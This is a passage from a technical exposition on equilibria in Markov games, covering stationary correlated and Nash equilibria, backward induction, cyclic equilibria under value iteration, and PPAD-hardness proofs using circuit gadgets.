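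If the mediator ignores what the drivers did at the first meeting, no equilibrium can match the combined payoff of 22.5 that the history-dependent policy gives them. A driver who commits to the same action at both meetings then faces the other's average behaviour, so the average of the two meetings' distributions must be a CCE of Chicken. No CCE of Chicken gives the drivers more than 10.5 between them, or 21 over two meetings.

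### Equilibria in Markov policies

Let π be a Markov policy, and let $\pi_{-i}(s)$ be the distribution of the other players' actions in state $s$ under π. If player $i$ deviates, the others continue to draw from $\pi_{-i}(s)$, and player $i$ chooses actions without seeing their draw or the recommendation. Write $V_i^{\dagger}(s)$ for the highest value that player $i$ can obtain in this way from state $s$. The policy π is an ε-perfect CCE if

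$$V_i^{\dagger}(s) - V_i^\pi(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every state } s.$$

A policy is a non-perfect ε-CCE if the inequality holds for values averaged over the first state, $V_i^\dagger(\mu) - V_i^\pi(\mu) \le \varepsilon$. Perfect and non-perfect Nash equilibria satisfy the same inequalities as the corresponding CCEs, but the players must also randomise independently in every state. Economists call a perfect Nash equilibrium in Markov policies a Markov perfect equilibrium.

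Perfect equilibria rule out empty threats. Suppose a newcomer can stay out of a market, for a payoff of 1, or enter it. If it enters, the established firm can start a price war, which leaves both with 0, or share the market, which gives each 2. If the newcomer expects a price war, it stays out, and the established firm gains nothing by changing its plan because play never reaches the state where it would start the war. This is an equilibrium from the first state, but it is not perfect, because after an entry the established firm would do better to share.

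If μ gives every state the same probability, the perfect and non-perfect versions of Nash equilibrium differ only in accuracy. In each state, a player's best deviation is worth at least as much as their own part of the equilibrium, so its gain is never negative. With $S$ states, the average gain is therefore at least $1/S$ times the gain from any one state, and a non-perfect Nash equilibrium with error $\varepsilon/S$ is an ε-perfect one. This argument fails for CCE because a player who deviates gives up the correlation, which can lower their payoff. For example, if a fair coin decides which driver in Chicken goes straight, each driver expects 4.5 from obeying and at most 4 from deviating. In a non-perfect CCE, such a loss in one state can offset a gain in another.

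### Why a Markov deviation is enough

When the other players follow a fixed stationary policy, player $i$'s expected reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and player $i$'s own action $b$. Write them as $\bar r_i(s,b)$ and $\bar P(s' \mid s,b)$. Player $i$ then faces a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with one player, and the best values satisfy

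$$V_i^\dagger(s) = \max_b \Big\{ (1-\gamma)\, \bar r_i(s,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,b)\, V_i^\dagger(s') \Big\}.$$

If we change each $V_i^\dagger(s')$ on the right by at most $d$, the result changes by at most $\gamma d$. Repeated substitution therefore converges to a unique solution, and a deterministic stationary policy that chooses a maximising action in each state attains it.

Player $i$ cannot improve on this by remembering the history. The equation implies that, whatever player $i$ does in state $s$, the weighted reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected $V_i^\dagger$ of the next state is at most $V_i^\dagger(s)$. Applying this to each of the first $T$ steps shows that the sum of their discounted rewards, plus $\gamma^T$ times the expected $V_i^\dagger$ of the state that follows, is also at most $V_i^\dagger(s)$. The last term vanishes as $T$ grows, so the total discounted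 reward is at most $V_i^\dagger(s)$. The same argument applies to time-dependent policies, except that the best response may then depend on the step.

The argument relies on the other players using fresh randomness at every step, so that their past actions give no information about their next ones. Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors twice, and a seed selects one action at random for both players to use in both rounds. Any Markov deviation has an average payoff of 0, the same as playing the selected action. But a player who remembers the opponent's first action can win the second round. In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) therefore allow history-dependent deviations whenever the players mix over several Markov policies. Garrido-Merchán points out that the argument also fails while the other players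 are still learning, because their policies then change during play.

Markov decision processes are easy to solve, so it is easy to check whether a given stationary policy is an equilibrium. Finding one is therefore in TFNP, provided that an equilibrium always exists.

### Stationary equilibria always exist

Shapley proved this for two-player zero-sum games by replacing the maximum in the equation above with the minimax value of a matrix game. Each entry of a state's matrix is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The minimax value of a matrix never changes by more than the largest change in its entries, so repeated substitution still converges. Playing minimax strategies in every state is then optimal for both players.

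Fink extended the result to any number of players with arbitrary rewards, and Takahashi proved a similar theorem in the same journal in 1964. Fink's proof maps each stationary profile $x$ to a set of profiles. It computes each player's best value against the others in $x$, as in the decision process above. The set contains every profile in which each player uses, in each state, a distribution over actions that is optimal for the current step, assuming these values from the next state on. The set is convex because a mixture of optimal actions is also optimal. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to functions whose outputs are sets, guarantees a profile that belongs to its own set. In such a profile every player plays a best response from every state, so it is a perfect Nash equilibrium and hence a perfect CCE.

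Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, proved that an equilibrium exists using only Brouwer's theorem. They applied Nash's function in every state, replacing the payoff of an action with the long-run value of taking it once and then returning to $x$. Their proof also shows that finding an approximate equilibrium is in PPAD.

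In a one-shot game, a CCE exists by the minimax theorem alone, because payoffs are linear in the distribution σ. Values in a Markov game are not linear in a stationary policy. For example, if play at a state continues only after one joint action, which has probability $p$, then play continues after two visits to that state with probability $p^2$. The proofs above therefore obtain stationary CCE from Nash equilibria.

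### Turn-based games

A Markov game is turn-based if in each state only one player, the state's controller, affects the rewards and the next state. Chess has this form. In these games, if each player independently follows their own part of a Markov ε-CCE, the result is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

To prove this, take a Markov ε-CCE π and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy under which each player independently draws actions from their marginal distribution under π. In each state, the rewards and the next state depend only on the controller's action, which has the same distribution under both policies. All players therefore have the same values under π and $\hat\pi$.

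Now suppose player $i$ deviates. In states that player $i$ controls, only the deviation matters. In other states, only the controller's action matters, and its distribution is the same under π and $\hat\pi$. Player $i$'s best deviation therefore has the same value against both policies, so no player gains more than ε by deviating from $\hat\pi$ either. The proof works for stationary and time-dependent policies and for perfect and non-perfect equilibria. Any algorithm that finds stationary CCE thus also finds stationary Nash equilibria of turn-based games.

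No two players act at once in these games, and Shapley noted that in the zero-sum case there are optimal strategies without randomness. Other cases can require it. As Hansen and Nie (2025) recount in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman found a two-player game whose only stationary equilibrium is mixed, although each player controls just one state and has two actions there. The following game has this property. The players share a ball, and whoever holds it can keep it or pass it. The discount factor is 3/4.

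| Holder | Action | Reward of player 1 | Reward of player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Keep | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 | Pass | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 | Keep | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 | Pass | 0 | 0 |

As in matching pennies, no pair of deterministic choices is stable. If player 2 always keeps the ball, player 1 wants to pass it. If player 1 always passes, player 2 does best to return the ball and receive it again. But if player 2 returns it, player 1 would rather keep it, and then player 2 wants to keep it too.

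In equilibrium, player 1 must be indifferent. Always keeping the ball has value 1, so passing must also have value 1. Since passing earns nothing now, player 1's value while player 2 holds the ball must be 4/3. If player 2 passes with probability $q$, that value is

$$(1-q)\Big(\tfrac14 \cdot 3 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac43\Big) + q \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot 1 = \tfrac74 - q,$$

so $q = 5/12$. The same calculation for player 2 shows that player 1 passes with probability 2/3. A mediator cannot improve on this with a stationary CCE, because the holder's action is the only one that counts.

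Hansen and Nie also showed that a two-player turn-based game with rational rewards and probabilities always has a stationary Nash equilibrium with rational probabilities. In some three-player games of this kind, every stationary Nash equilibrium involves irrational probabilities.

### Is stationarity worth insisting on?

A stationary policy is short because it needs only one distribution per state. A time-dependent policy needs one for every state and step, and a history-dependent policy may need one for every possible history. With one state and four joint actions, there are about a trillion histories after twenty steps. Players following a stationary policy also don't need to know the current step or what happened before. This is natural in a discounted game, because the future from a given state looks the same whether play reaches it at step 1 or step 1,000. Deng, Li and colleagues also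 cite Solan and Vieille's argument that stationary equilibria involve no empty threats, which holds for the perfect version.

One argument against stationary policies is that they can prevent cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a single state, a player's action has no effect on what a stationary opponent does later, so the only stationary equilibrium is to defect every time. Gan and Majumdar point out that tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the opponent's last move, requires memory. The state can store that memory, as it does in their game that ends after a defection, which is why cooperating in that game is a stationary policy. But if the state has to record the last $k$ joint actions, the number of states grows exponentially with $k$.

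Stationarity can also make computation harder. Gan and Majumdar study how to find the correlated equilibrium that maximizes a mediator's own total reward. Even with two players besides the mediator, at most four actions each and three steps, it is NP-hard to find a stationary policy with a value within a small constant of the best, even if the policy may violate the equilibrium conditions by a small constant. The same holds for time-dependent policies. But for history-dependent policies, they give a polynomial-time algorithm when the number of players, the discount factor and the two tolerances are fixed.

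Their algorithm avoids listing histories by computing, for each state, the set of value vectors that some equilibrium can achieve. Each set starts as a box containing every possible vector. In each round, the algorithm keeps only the vectors that some distribution over joint actions can produce, using vectors from the current sets as rewards for obeying the mediator and punishments for deviating. The sets shrink towards the true ones. During play, the mediator needs to remember only the vector currently promised to the players, and computes the next distribution from it.

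This objection concerns the best equilibrium. If any equilibrium will do, a CCE is easy to compute by working backwards from a last step, provided the policy can depend on the step. Such a policy is not stationary, but the players still don't have to remember the history.

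## Bounded horizons: solving the game backwards

When a game ends after a known number of steps, each state at the last step is a one-shot game, and the usual methods find a CCE of it. The players' expected payoffs under that CCE are their values for reaching the state. With these values, each state at the previous step also becomes a one-shot game, and the process repeats back to the first step. This method, called backward induction, requires known rewards and transition probabilities. Daskalakis and colleagues treat it as folklore.

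The resulting policy usually depends on the step. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) points out that a game with a last step may not have a stationary equilibrium, even with a single player. Suppose a worker can earn 1 per step by staying in a job, or leave with a final payout of 2. Over three steps, the best plan is to stay twice and then leave, for a total of 4. No policy that ignores the step number can do this every time.

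### The algorithm

Take a game with $H$ steps and $S$ states in which players add up their rewards without discounting. Let $V_{i,h}(s)$ be what player $i$ expects to earn from step $h$ onwards, starting in state $s$, and set $V_{i,H+1}(s) = 0$ for all players and states. For $h = H, H-1, \dots, 1$ and every state $s$, the algorithm forms the one-shot game with payoffs

$$F_i(a) = r_i(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{i,h+1}(s'),$$

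finds a CCE of it, and stores this CCE as $\pi_h(s)$. It then sets $V_{i,h}(s)$ to the expected value of $F_i(a)$ when $a$ comes from $\pi_h(s)$.

The policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_H)$ is a perfect CCE. To prove this, let $V_{i,h}^\dagger(s)$ be the most that player $i$ can expect by deviating from step $h$ onwards. After the last step, $V_i^\dagger$ and $V_i$ are both zero. Now suppose that $V_{i,h+1}^\dagger(s') \le V_{i,h+1}(s')$ in every state $s'$. A player who chooses $b$ in state $s$ at step $h$ gets the immediate reward and then at most $V_{i,h+1}(s')$, so

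$$V_{i,h}^\dagger(s) \le \max_b\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_h(s)}\, F_i(b, a_{-i}) \le V_{i,h}(s),$$

where the last inequality is the CCE condition of the one-shot game. Working back to step 1 proves the claim for every state and every step.

The proof covers more deviations than the definition of a CCE requires. A player also can't gain by ignoring the mediator at one step and obeying again from the next, because obeying from step $h+1$ onwards is worth exactly $V_{i,h+1}(s')$.

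If the algorithm finds only a δ-CCE of each one-shot game, the last inequality gains an extra δ at every step, and $\pi$ is an $H\delta$-CCE. So to guarantee an error of ε, we need δ = ε/H. The bound cannot be improved in general, because a single player who picks an action worth δ less than the best one at each of the $H$ steps loses $H\delta$ in total.

The fractions needed to write the values exactly may get longer at each step, so a program has to round them, which also causes errors. If it rounds each value by at most $\rho$, the recorded value at step 1 may overstate what obeying earns by up to $H\rho$ and understate what deviating earns by up to another $H\rho$, for a total error of at most $2H\rho$.

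The algorithm solves $HS$ one-shot games. With 50 states, 30 steps and two players with ten actions each, it solves 1,500 games with 100 joint actions each, and filling in their payoff tables takes 15 million multiplications. With many players the tables become too large, but the ellipsoid method needs only the expected payoffs when players randomize independently. These are easy to compute if the game's short description gives each player's expected reward and the next-state probabilities under such play.

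Having too many states is a different problem. *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (Kearns, Mansour and Singh, 2013) handles it by computing a strategy only for the players' current state. For each joint action, the algorithm samples some next states from a simulator and calls itself on each one to estimate its value. The time per state doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps. The players also have to use the same random samples, because a tiny difference in the estimated payoffs can lead them to different equilibria, and strategies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together.

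### The choice made later changes the earlier game

In one two-step game, each player first chooses $a$ or $b$. If both choose $a$, they play Chicken at the second step. Otherwise, each receives a reward of 3 at the second step. At the first step, a player who chooses $b$ while the other chooses $a$ receives 1.8, and all other rewards are 0.

Backward induction starts with Chicken. Suppose it selects an equilibrium worth $v$ to each driver. The first step then becomes this one-shot game:

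| | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| **$a$** | $v$, $v$ | 3, 4.8 |
| **$b$** | 4.8, 3 | 3, 3 |

The correlated equilibrium in which the drivers never crash gives each player $v = 5$. Then $(a,a)$ is an equilibrium of the first step, because a player who switches to $b$ gets only 4.8. The mixed Nash equilibrium of Chicken gives each player only $v = 14/3$, about 4.67, so a player gains by switching to $b$. In that case no CCE of the first step puts any probability on $(a,a)$, since a player who commits to $b$ gains whenever $(a,a)$ would have been played and loses nothing otherwise. The players therefore never reach Chicken, and together they earn at most 7.8 instead of 10.

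Both policies are perfect CCE of the two-step game, and the algorithm may return either one. If every one-shot game has two equilibria, the algorithm can make its choices in as many as $2^{HS}$ ways.

Picking the best equilibrium for the players in every state doesn't always lead to the best equilibrium overall. Suppose the second step is now a coordination game unless both players chose $a$. The players get 3 each if both pick $x$, 2 each if both pick $y$, and nothing if they differ. Both picking $y$ is an equilibrium, though worse for both players than both picking $x$. If they would both pick $y$ after someone chose $b$, then choosing $b$ alone is worth only 3.8, and $(a,a)$ is stable even when Chicken is worth only 14/3. Gan and Majumdar's hardness result for time-dependent policies concerns choices like these. Finding some equilibrium is easy because the algorithm doesn't have to account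 for how its choices affect earlier steps.

### Nash equilibria, one step at a time

If we use a Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game instead of a CCE, the same proof applies. Players then randomise independently in every state, so the result is a perfect time-dependent Nash equilibrium. Kearns and colleagues proved this for any rule that selects one Nash equilibrium from each one-shot game.

Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, observe that finding a Nash equilibrium of a game with a known last step is as hard as finding one of a one-shot game, up to polynomial factors. It is at least as hard because a one-shot game is the case with one state and one step, and no harder because backward induction solves the longer game with $HS$ calls to a method for one-shot games.

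The one-shot games are easy to solve in two cases. If there are two players with opposite interests, a linear program solves each game. All equilibria of such a game have the same value, so the choice among them doesn't affect earlier steps. In a turn-based game, only the controller's action matters, so the controller picks an action with the highest payoff $F_i$, breaking ties arbitrarily, and doesn't need to randomize. A time-dependent Nash equilibrium of a turn-based game is therefore easy to compute for any number of players, and only a stationary one is hard.

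### Cutting off a discounted game

A discounted game has no last step, but the rewards after step $H$ carry only a fraction $\gamma^H$ of the total weight. Since $\gamma \le e^{-(1-\gamma)}$, this fraction is at most ε for

$$H = \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

We can run backward induction on the first $H$ steps, using the payoffs $(1-\gamma)\, r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{i,h+1}(s')$, and let the players act arbitrarily afterwards. If γ = 0.9 and H = 30, the later steps carry about 4.2 per cent of the total weight. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so a deviation can change a player's later rewards by at most 2 per step, and the player gains at most twice the remaining weight, about 0.085. To keep the gain within ε = 0.05, 36 steps are enough.

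Discounting also limits how errors accumulate. If each one-shot game is solved with error δ, the error at step $h$ adds at most $\gamma^{h-1}\delta$ to the error at the start, so the total is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. For γ = 0.9 this bound is 10δ, however many steps there are.

The number of steps grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the same ε, γ = 0.99 requires 300 steps, and $\gamma = 1 - 2^{-50}$, which takes only fifty binary digits to write down, would require more than $10^{15}$. Jin and colleagues therefore call the method polynomial only when $1/(1-\gamma)$ is polynomial in the size of the game.

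The guarantee holds from every starting state, but only at the start of play. By step 29, the policy is about to become arbitrary, and the players may have good reason to abandon it. Such a deviation is compatible with the guarantee only because its gain is tiny when measured from the first step.

### Iterating forever

If the policy for the first step stopped changing as the horizon grew, using it at every step would give a stationary equilibrium. Value iteration builds on this idea by repeating the backward step with discounted payoffs until the values settle. If the values change very little from one round to the next, the latest policy is a stationary approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to that change.

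In two-player zero-sum games the values always converge, because each round of Shapley's method multiplies the distance between any two sets of values by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, thirty rounds reduce the distance to the fixed point to at most about 4.2 per cent of its initial value. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) states that neither player could improve on a stationary policy by using one that remembers the history. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) proves convergence for zero-sum games with more players in which one central player interacts separately with each of the others.

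In general games, a small change in the values can produce a large change in the equilibrium. In the two-step example, when $v = 4.81$, $(a,a)$ is an equilibrium of the first step with a total payoff of 9.62. When $v = 4.79$, it is not an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has a total payoff above 7.8. If we select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, lowering each player's later value by 0.02 therefore lowers their total payoff by 1.82.

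Kearns and colleagues found that value iteration always converges in general games if it uses each player's security level, the payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the other does. But the strategies it finds may not form an equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, swerving guarantees a driver the most, a payoff of at least 2, but if both drivers swerve, each would rather go straight.

### A game that never settles

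The game with the ball in the previous section comes from Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005). A holder who keeps the ball earns 1 and one who passes it earns 0, but player 1 earns 3 whenever player 2 keeps it, and player 2 earns 3 whenever player 1 passes it. The discount factor is 3/4, so the holder compares

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 \cdot (\text{value of holding the ball next}) \quad \text{with} \quad \tfrac34 \cdot (\text{value of the other player holding it next}).$$

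Passing is better when the second value exceeds the first by more than 1/3. The table shows the backward induction from the last step, and its two "benefit" columns give the second value minus the first for each player.

| Steps left | Benefit to player 1 of not holding the ball next | Player 1, if holding | Benefit to player 2 of not holding the ball next | Player 2, if holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
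| 1 | 0 | keep | 0 | keep |
| 2 | 0.50 | pass | −0.25 | keep |
| 3 | 0.75 | pass | 0.50 | pass |
| 4 | −0.56 | keep | 0.38 | pass |
| 5 | −0.25 | keep | 0 | keep |
| 6 | 0.31 | keep | −0.25 | keep |
| 7 | 0.73 | pass | −0.44 | keep |
| 8 | 0.75 | pass | 0.50 | pass |

With one step left, both players keep the ball. With two left, player 1 passes it, because player 2 will then keep it and player 1 will earn 3. With three left, player 2 also passes, because player 1 will pass it back and player 2 will earn 3. Because player 2 passes with three left, player 1 no longer gains by passing with four left and keeps the ball. Player 2 then has no reason to pass with five left. The benefits with eight steps left are the same as with three, so the pattern repeats every five steps indefinitely. The best first move in a 30-step game therefore differs from the best first move in a 32-step game.

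The holder's value changes continuously, because it is the larger of two numbers, but the other player's value jumps when the holder switches actions. With six steps left, player 1 prefers to keep the ball by a margin of only 1/64, but the choice makes a difference of 15/16 to player 2.

In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 passes with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. Value iteration starting from zero never approaches it under any rule for selecting equilibria, because there are never ties to break. Zinkevich and colleagues also proved that no other starting values help if the rule maximises the players' total payoff. Kearns and colleagues gave another counterexample, in which value iteration returns infinitely often to policies that are not even approximate equilibria.

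### Cyclic equilibria

The five policies in the rows for seven down to three steps left still make a good equilibrium if the players keep repeating them in that order. At every step, each player's action is the best reply to the rest of the cycle, so neither player can gain by deviating. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium. Unlike tit-for-tat, it doesn't react to what the players did earlier, so they need only a clock to follow it. In the cycle, holding the ball is always worth at least 1.07 to either player, compared with 1 in the stationary equilibrium.

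Value iteration always produces an approximate cycle if it runs for long enough, because the values are bounded and two rounds must eventually have nearly the same values. The policies between those two rounds form an approximate cyclic equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues left open how many rounds this takes and how long the cycle is.

In their experiments the cycles were usually short. They ran value iteration for 1,000 rounds on random turn-based games with two to five states and two to ten actions, and it reached a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99 per cent of them. In nearly half of the games where it didn't find a stationary equilibrium, no deterministic one existed. In the rest, one existed but value iteration did not reach it. In 26 per cent of random simultaneous-move games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the selection rules they tried reached a stationary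 equilibrium. The rule that maximises total payoff found a cycle about 99 per cent of the time.

These experiments used random games with a discount factor of 3/4, so they give little evidence about patient players. Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006), in slides with the same title, give a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to quit or pass the move to the other. If A quits, A gets 1 and B gets −2. If B quits, A gets 2 and B gets −1. A prefers to wait for B to quit, unless the wait is long enough for discounting to reduce the 2 to 1. The cycle has four policies at γ = 2/3, eight at γ = 0.9 and 693,149 at γ = 0.999999. For γ close to 1, its length is about $\ln 2/(1-\gamma)$, which grows at the same rate as the cut-off $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$.

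Value iteration also discards information needed to find a stationary equilibrium. It chooses a policy from the value of each action to each player, but Zinkevich and colleagues proved that two games can agree on all of these values and still have different stationary equilibria. In the ball game, player 1 is indifferent between keeping and passing, so player 1's payoffs don't determine the probability 2/3. The probability has to be 2/3 to make player 2 indifferent.

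The missing information is in the values of the states. If player 1 has the ball, player 2's value is the average of what player 2 gets when player 1 keeps it and when player 1 passes it, weighted by player 1's probabilities. Jin and colleagues use this for all turn-based games to find the policy with a linear program, given the equilibrium value of every state to every player. Without these values, one can try every point on a fine grid of candidate values. This takes polynomial time when the number of players and states is fixed, but with two players, ten states and a hundred grid points per value, there are already $10^{40}$ candidates.

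## Why stationary equilibria are hard, even correlated ones

In a stationary equilibrium, the players' actions in each state must be a good reply to the same policy from the next state onwards. Play may return to the state where it began, so the policy there can depend on itself. Generalized circuits have the same circularity, since a gate's output can feed back into its own input. Daskalakis and colleagues use this to turn any such circuit into a Markov game whose stationary equilibria all contain a solution to the circuit.

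### The two theorems

The first theorem shows that, for some constant ε > 0, it is PPAD-hard to find a stationary ε-perfect CCE in two-player games with discount factor 1/2. "Perfect" means that the no-gain condition holds from every starting state.

The second theorem covers non-perfect equilibria, which limit a player's gain from deviating only on average over the initial distribution. For two players and discount factor 1/2, finding a stationary CCE with error $c/S$ is PPAD-hard for some constant $c > 0$, where $S$ is the number of states. Finding one with constant error is also PPAD-hard under the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which is that generalized circuits remain hard to solve even when a small fraction of the gates may fail.

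The games in the proof have two players, two actions per player, and heavy discounting, and only the number of states grows. A one-shot game with two players and two actions each is trivial to solve, because its table has only four cells.

All the hard games are turn-based, so if the players independently play their own parts of a Markov ε-CCE, they play an ε-Nash equilibrium. An algorithm that found stationary CCE in every two-player game would therefore find stationary Nash equilibria in these games, so it is enough to prove that these Nash equilibria are hard to find.

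### A state for every node

Each node of the circuit becomes a state with two actions, 0 and 1, and the node's value is the probability of action 1 there. A stationary policy therefore assigns each node a number between 0 and 1, as a solution to the circuit must. For each type of gate, Daskalakis and colleagues build a gadget with a constant number of states, whose rewards and transitions make these numbers satisfy the gate. The gadgets resemble the small games that do arithmetic in the hardness proof for Nash equilibria, where an auxiliary player compares the output of a gate with its target. In the Markov game, a helper state $w$ replaces the auxiliary player, and the player who controls $w$ makes the comparison by choosing where play goes next.

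The following gadget computes a weighted sum. The inputs are the states $v_1$ and $v_2$ with values $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the output is the state $v_3$ with value $x_3$. Player 2 controls all three, and player 1 controls $w$.

| State | Controller | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | player 1 | 0 | $v_1$ or $v_2$, with probability 1/2 each | 1 to player 2 |
| $w$ | player 1 | 1 | $v_3$ | none |
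| $v_3$ | player 2 | 0 | exit | none |
| $v_3$ | player 2 | 1 | $w$ | β to player 1 |
| exit | nobody | none | exit, forever | 1/2 to player 2 at every step |

Player 1 also earns α whenever player 2 takes action 1 at $v_1$, and ψ whenever player 2 does so at $v_2$. Player 2 earns nothing immediately at these states, so only later rewards affect their choice there.

Player 1 compares two expected rewards at $w$. Action 0 leads to an input, which pays $(\alpha x_1 + \psi x_2)/2$ on average, and action 1 leads to the output, which pays $\beta x_3$. The two are equal when

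$$x_3 = \frac{\alpha x_1 + \psi x_2}{2\beta}.$$

If α = ψ = β = 0.5, the output should be the average of the inputs. For inputs 0.8 and 0.4, action 0 yields 0.3 and action 1 yields $0.5\,x_3$, and these are equal at the target $x_3 = 0.6$.

Rewards further in the future could upset this comparison, because play continues from the inputs and the output into other gadgets. A small discount factor keeps them small. Player 1's rewards all lie between 0 and 1, so everything after the next step changes the difference between the two actions by at most $2\gamma^2$. If $x_3$ is off target by ε, player 1 therefore prefers one action by at least

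$$\gamma|\beta|\varepsilon - 2\gamma^2.$$

With γ = 0.01 this is $0.005\,\varepsilon - 0.0002$, which is positive as soon as ε exceeds 0.04.

Suppose the output is too high, say 0.9. Going to $v_3$ gives player 1 a reward of 0.45 at the next step, and going to an input gives 0.3. After discounting, player 1 therefore prefers action 1 by at least 0.0013 and always takes it. Player 2 earns a reward at $w$ only if player 1 takes action 0, so moving from $v_3$ to $w$ is worth at most 0.0001 to player 2, while moving to the exit is worth 0.005. Player 2 should therefore never take action 1 at $v_3$, which contradicts the output of 0.9, since that means player 2 takes action 1 there with probability 0.9.

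If the output is too low, say 0.3, going to $v_3$ is worth only 0.15, so player 1 always takes action 0 at $w$. Moving from $v_3$ to $w$ is then worth at least 0.0099 to player 2, compared with 0.005 at the exit. Player 2 should therefore always take action 1, and the output cannot stay at 0.3. The same reasoning rules out every output more than 0.04 away from 0.6. In equilibrium, player 1 must randomise at $w$, taking action 0 about half the time, since otherwise player 2 would strictly prefer one of the actions at $v_3$.

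If the target is above 1, player 1 always takes action 0 at $w$, player 2 always takes action 1 at $v_3$, and the output is 1, which is the correct truncated value.

The other gates need only small changes. A negative weight becomes a negative reward at that input, which may double the error term. In a comparison gate, action 0 at $w$ leads to $v_1$ and action 1 leads to $v_2$. Player 1 gets the same reward for action 1 at both inputs, and player 2 gets the reward at $w$ when player 1 takes action 1. If $x_2$ is clearly larger than $x_1$, player 1 always goes to $v_2$ and the output is 1. Near a tie, player 1 may do anything, so the output can take any value, which the gate's definition permits. For a constant node with value 0 or 1, player 2 receives an immediate reward for the required action that outweighs all later rewards.

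### From approximate equilibria to correct gates

The argument about the output assumed that a player who prefers an action always takes it. An ε-Nash equilibrium doesn't guarantee this unless it is well-supported. Daskalakis and colleagues fix this in two steps.

They first show that in an ε-perfect Nash equilibrium no player can gain more than ε by changing their action in a single state and then returning to the policy. Suppose player $i$ switches to their best such action in every state at once. The total gain from a starting state $s$ equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ times a weighted average of the single-state gains, where each state's weight is its discounted share of the time. None of these gains is negative, and $s$ has a weight of at least $1-\gamma$ because play starts there. So the total gain is at least the single-state gain at $s$, and the equilibrium condition limits the total gain to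 ε.

In the second step, they delete from each state every action that falls short of the best by more than $k$ times that state's single-state gain, and rescale the remaining probabilities. For large $k$ the deleted actions have little probability, so the players' values barely change. Choosing $k$ to balance the two sources of error gives a policy in which every action that a player uses is within

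$$6\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}}$$

of the best. This well-supported property is the one that the gadgets need.

The square root makes the final constant tiny. To keep the sum gate's output within 0.1 of its target at γ = 0.01, the well-supported error can be at most $0.0005 - 0.0002 = 0.0003$, so the equilibrium error can be at most about $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$. A different discount factor would hardly help, because $\gamma|\beta|\varepsilon - 2\gamma^2$ is largest at $\gamma = |\beta|\varepsilon/4$, here 0.0125, where it is only about 0.00031. But the bound doesn't depend on the size of the circuit, and Rubinstein proved that generalized circuits are PPAD-hard for some constant error, so perfect equilibria are PPAD-hard for some constant error too.

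### Raising the discount factor to 1/2

The gadget cannot work unmodified at γ = 1/2, because the margin is then $|\beta|\varepsilon/2 - 1/2$. This is never positive, so later rewards could outweigh the comparison at $w$.

The remedy uses the fact that discounting is equivalent to a chance of stopping. From the game with γ = 0.01, we build a new game with discount factor 1/2. At each step, the new game follows the old transition rule with probability 0.02 and otherwise moves to a final state where nobody earns anything. Play is still going at step $h$ with probability $0.02^{h-1}$, and a reward at that step is discounted by $(1/2)^{h-1}$, so its overall weight is $0.01^{h-1}$, as before.

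Every stationary policy of the old game is also a policy of the new one, and the players compare their options in the same way. Values are normalised by $1-\gamma$, which falls from 0.99 to 0.5, so all values and gains are multiplied by about 0.505. In the example, the error the proof tolerates falls from $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ to about $1.25 \times 10^{-9}$, which is still a constant. The same construction gives hardness for every constant discount factor above 0.01, with a survival probability of $0.01/\gamma$.

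### Two players instead of one per state

If a different player controlled each state, the gadgets could be combined directly. The rewards α, ψ and β would go to the controller of one helper state, who would receive no rewards from any other gate. This construction already proves hardness for games with as many players as states.

With two players, the gadgets can interfere. One danger is that a player earns a reward for their own action. If player 1 controlled $v_3$ as well as $w$, they would take action 1 at $v_3$ and collect β. Giving all circuit nodes to player 2 and all helper states to player 1 avoids this. But player 1 then compares values in every gate, and different gates may need different rewards at the same node. For example, $v$ may be the output of a gate that needs a reward of 0.5 at $v$ and also an input to another gate that needs 0.25. A state can give player 1 only one reward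 for action 1, and if that reward is 0.5, the second gate gives its input twice the intended weight.

Daskalakis and colleagues rule out such conflicts with a condition on the circuit that they call a valid colouring. They prove that any circuit can be rewritten as an equivalent one that satisfies this condition, and then replace the gates with gadgets.

For the sum gadget above, the colour of a node can be the reward that player 1 receives there, and copying can change the colour. To copy $v$, which pays 0.5, to a new node $v'$ that pays 0.25, let the helper's action 0 lead to $v$ with probability 1/2 and to the exit otherwise, and let action 1 lead to $v'$. Player 1 is indifferent when

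$$\tfrac12 \cdot 0.5\,x = 0.25\,x',$$

which means $x' = x$. If each gate reads its own copies of its inputs, every copy can have the reward that its gate needs. A node's original then has only its own gate and some copy gates to satisfy, and the copy gates can adjust their probabilities to whatever it pays. Each gate has at most two inputs, so the circuit at most triples in size. The copies add small errors, and the gadgets absorb these if their own error is a little smaller.

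### Averages and broken gates

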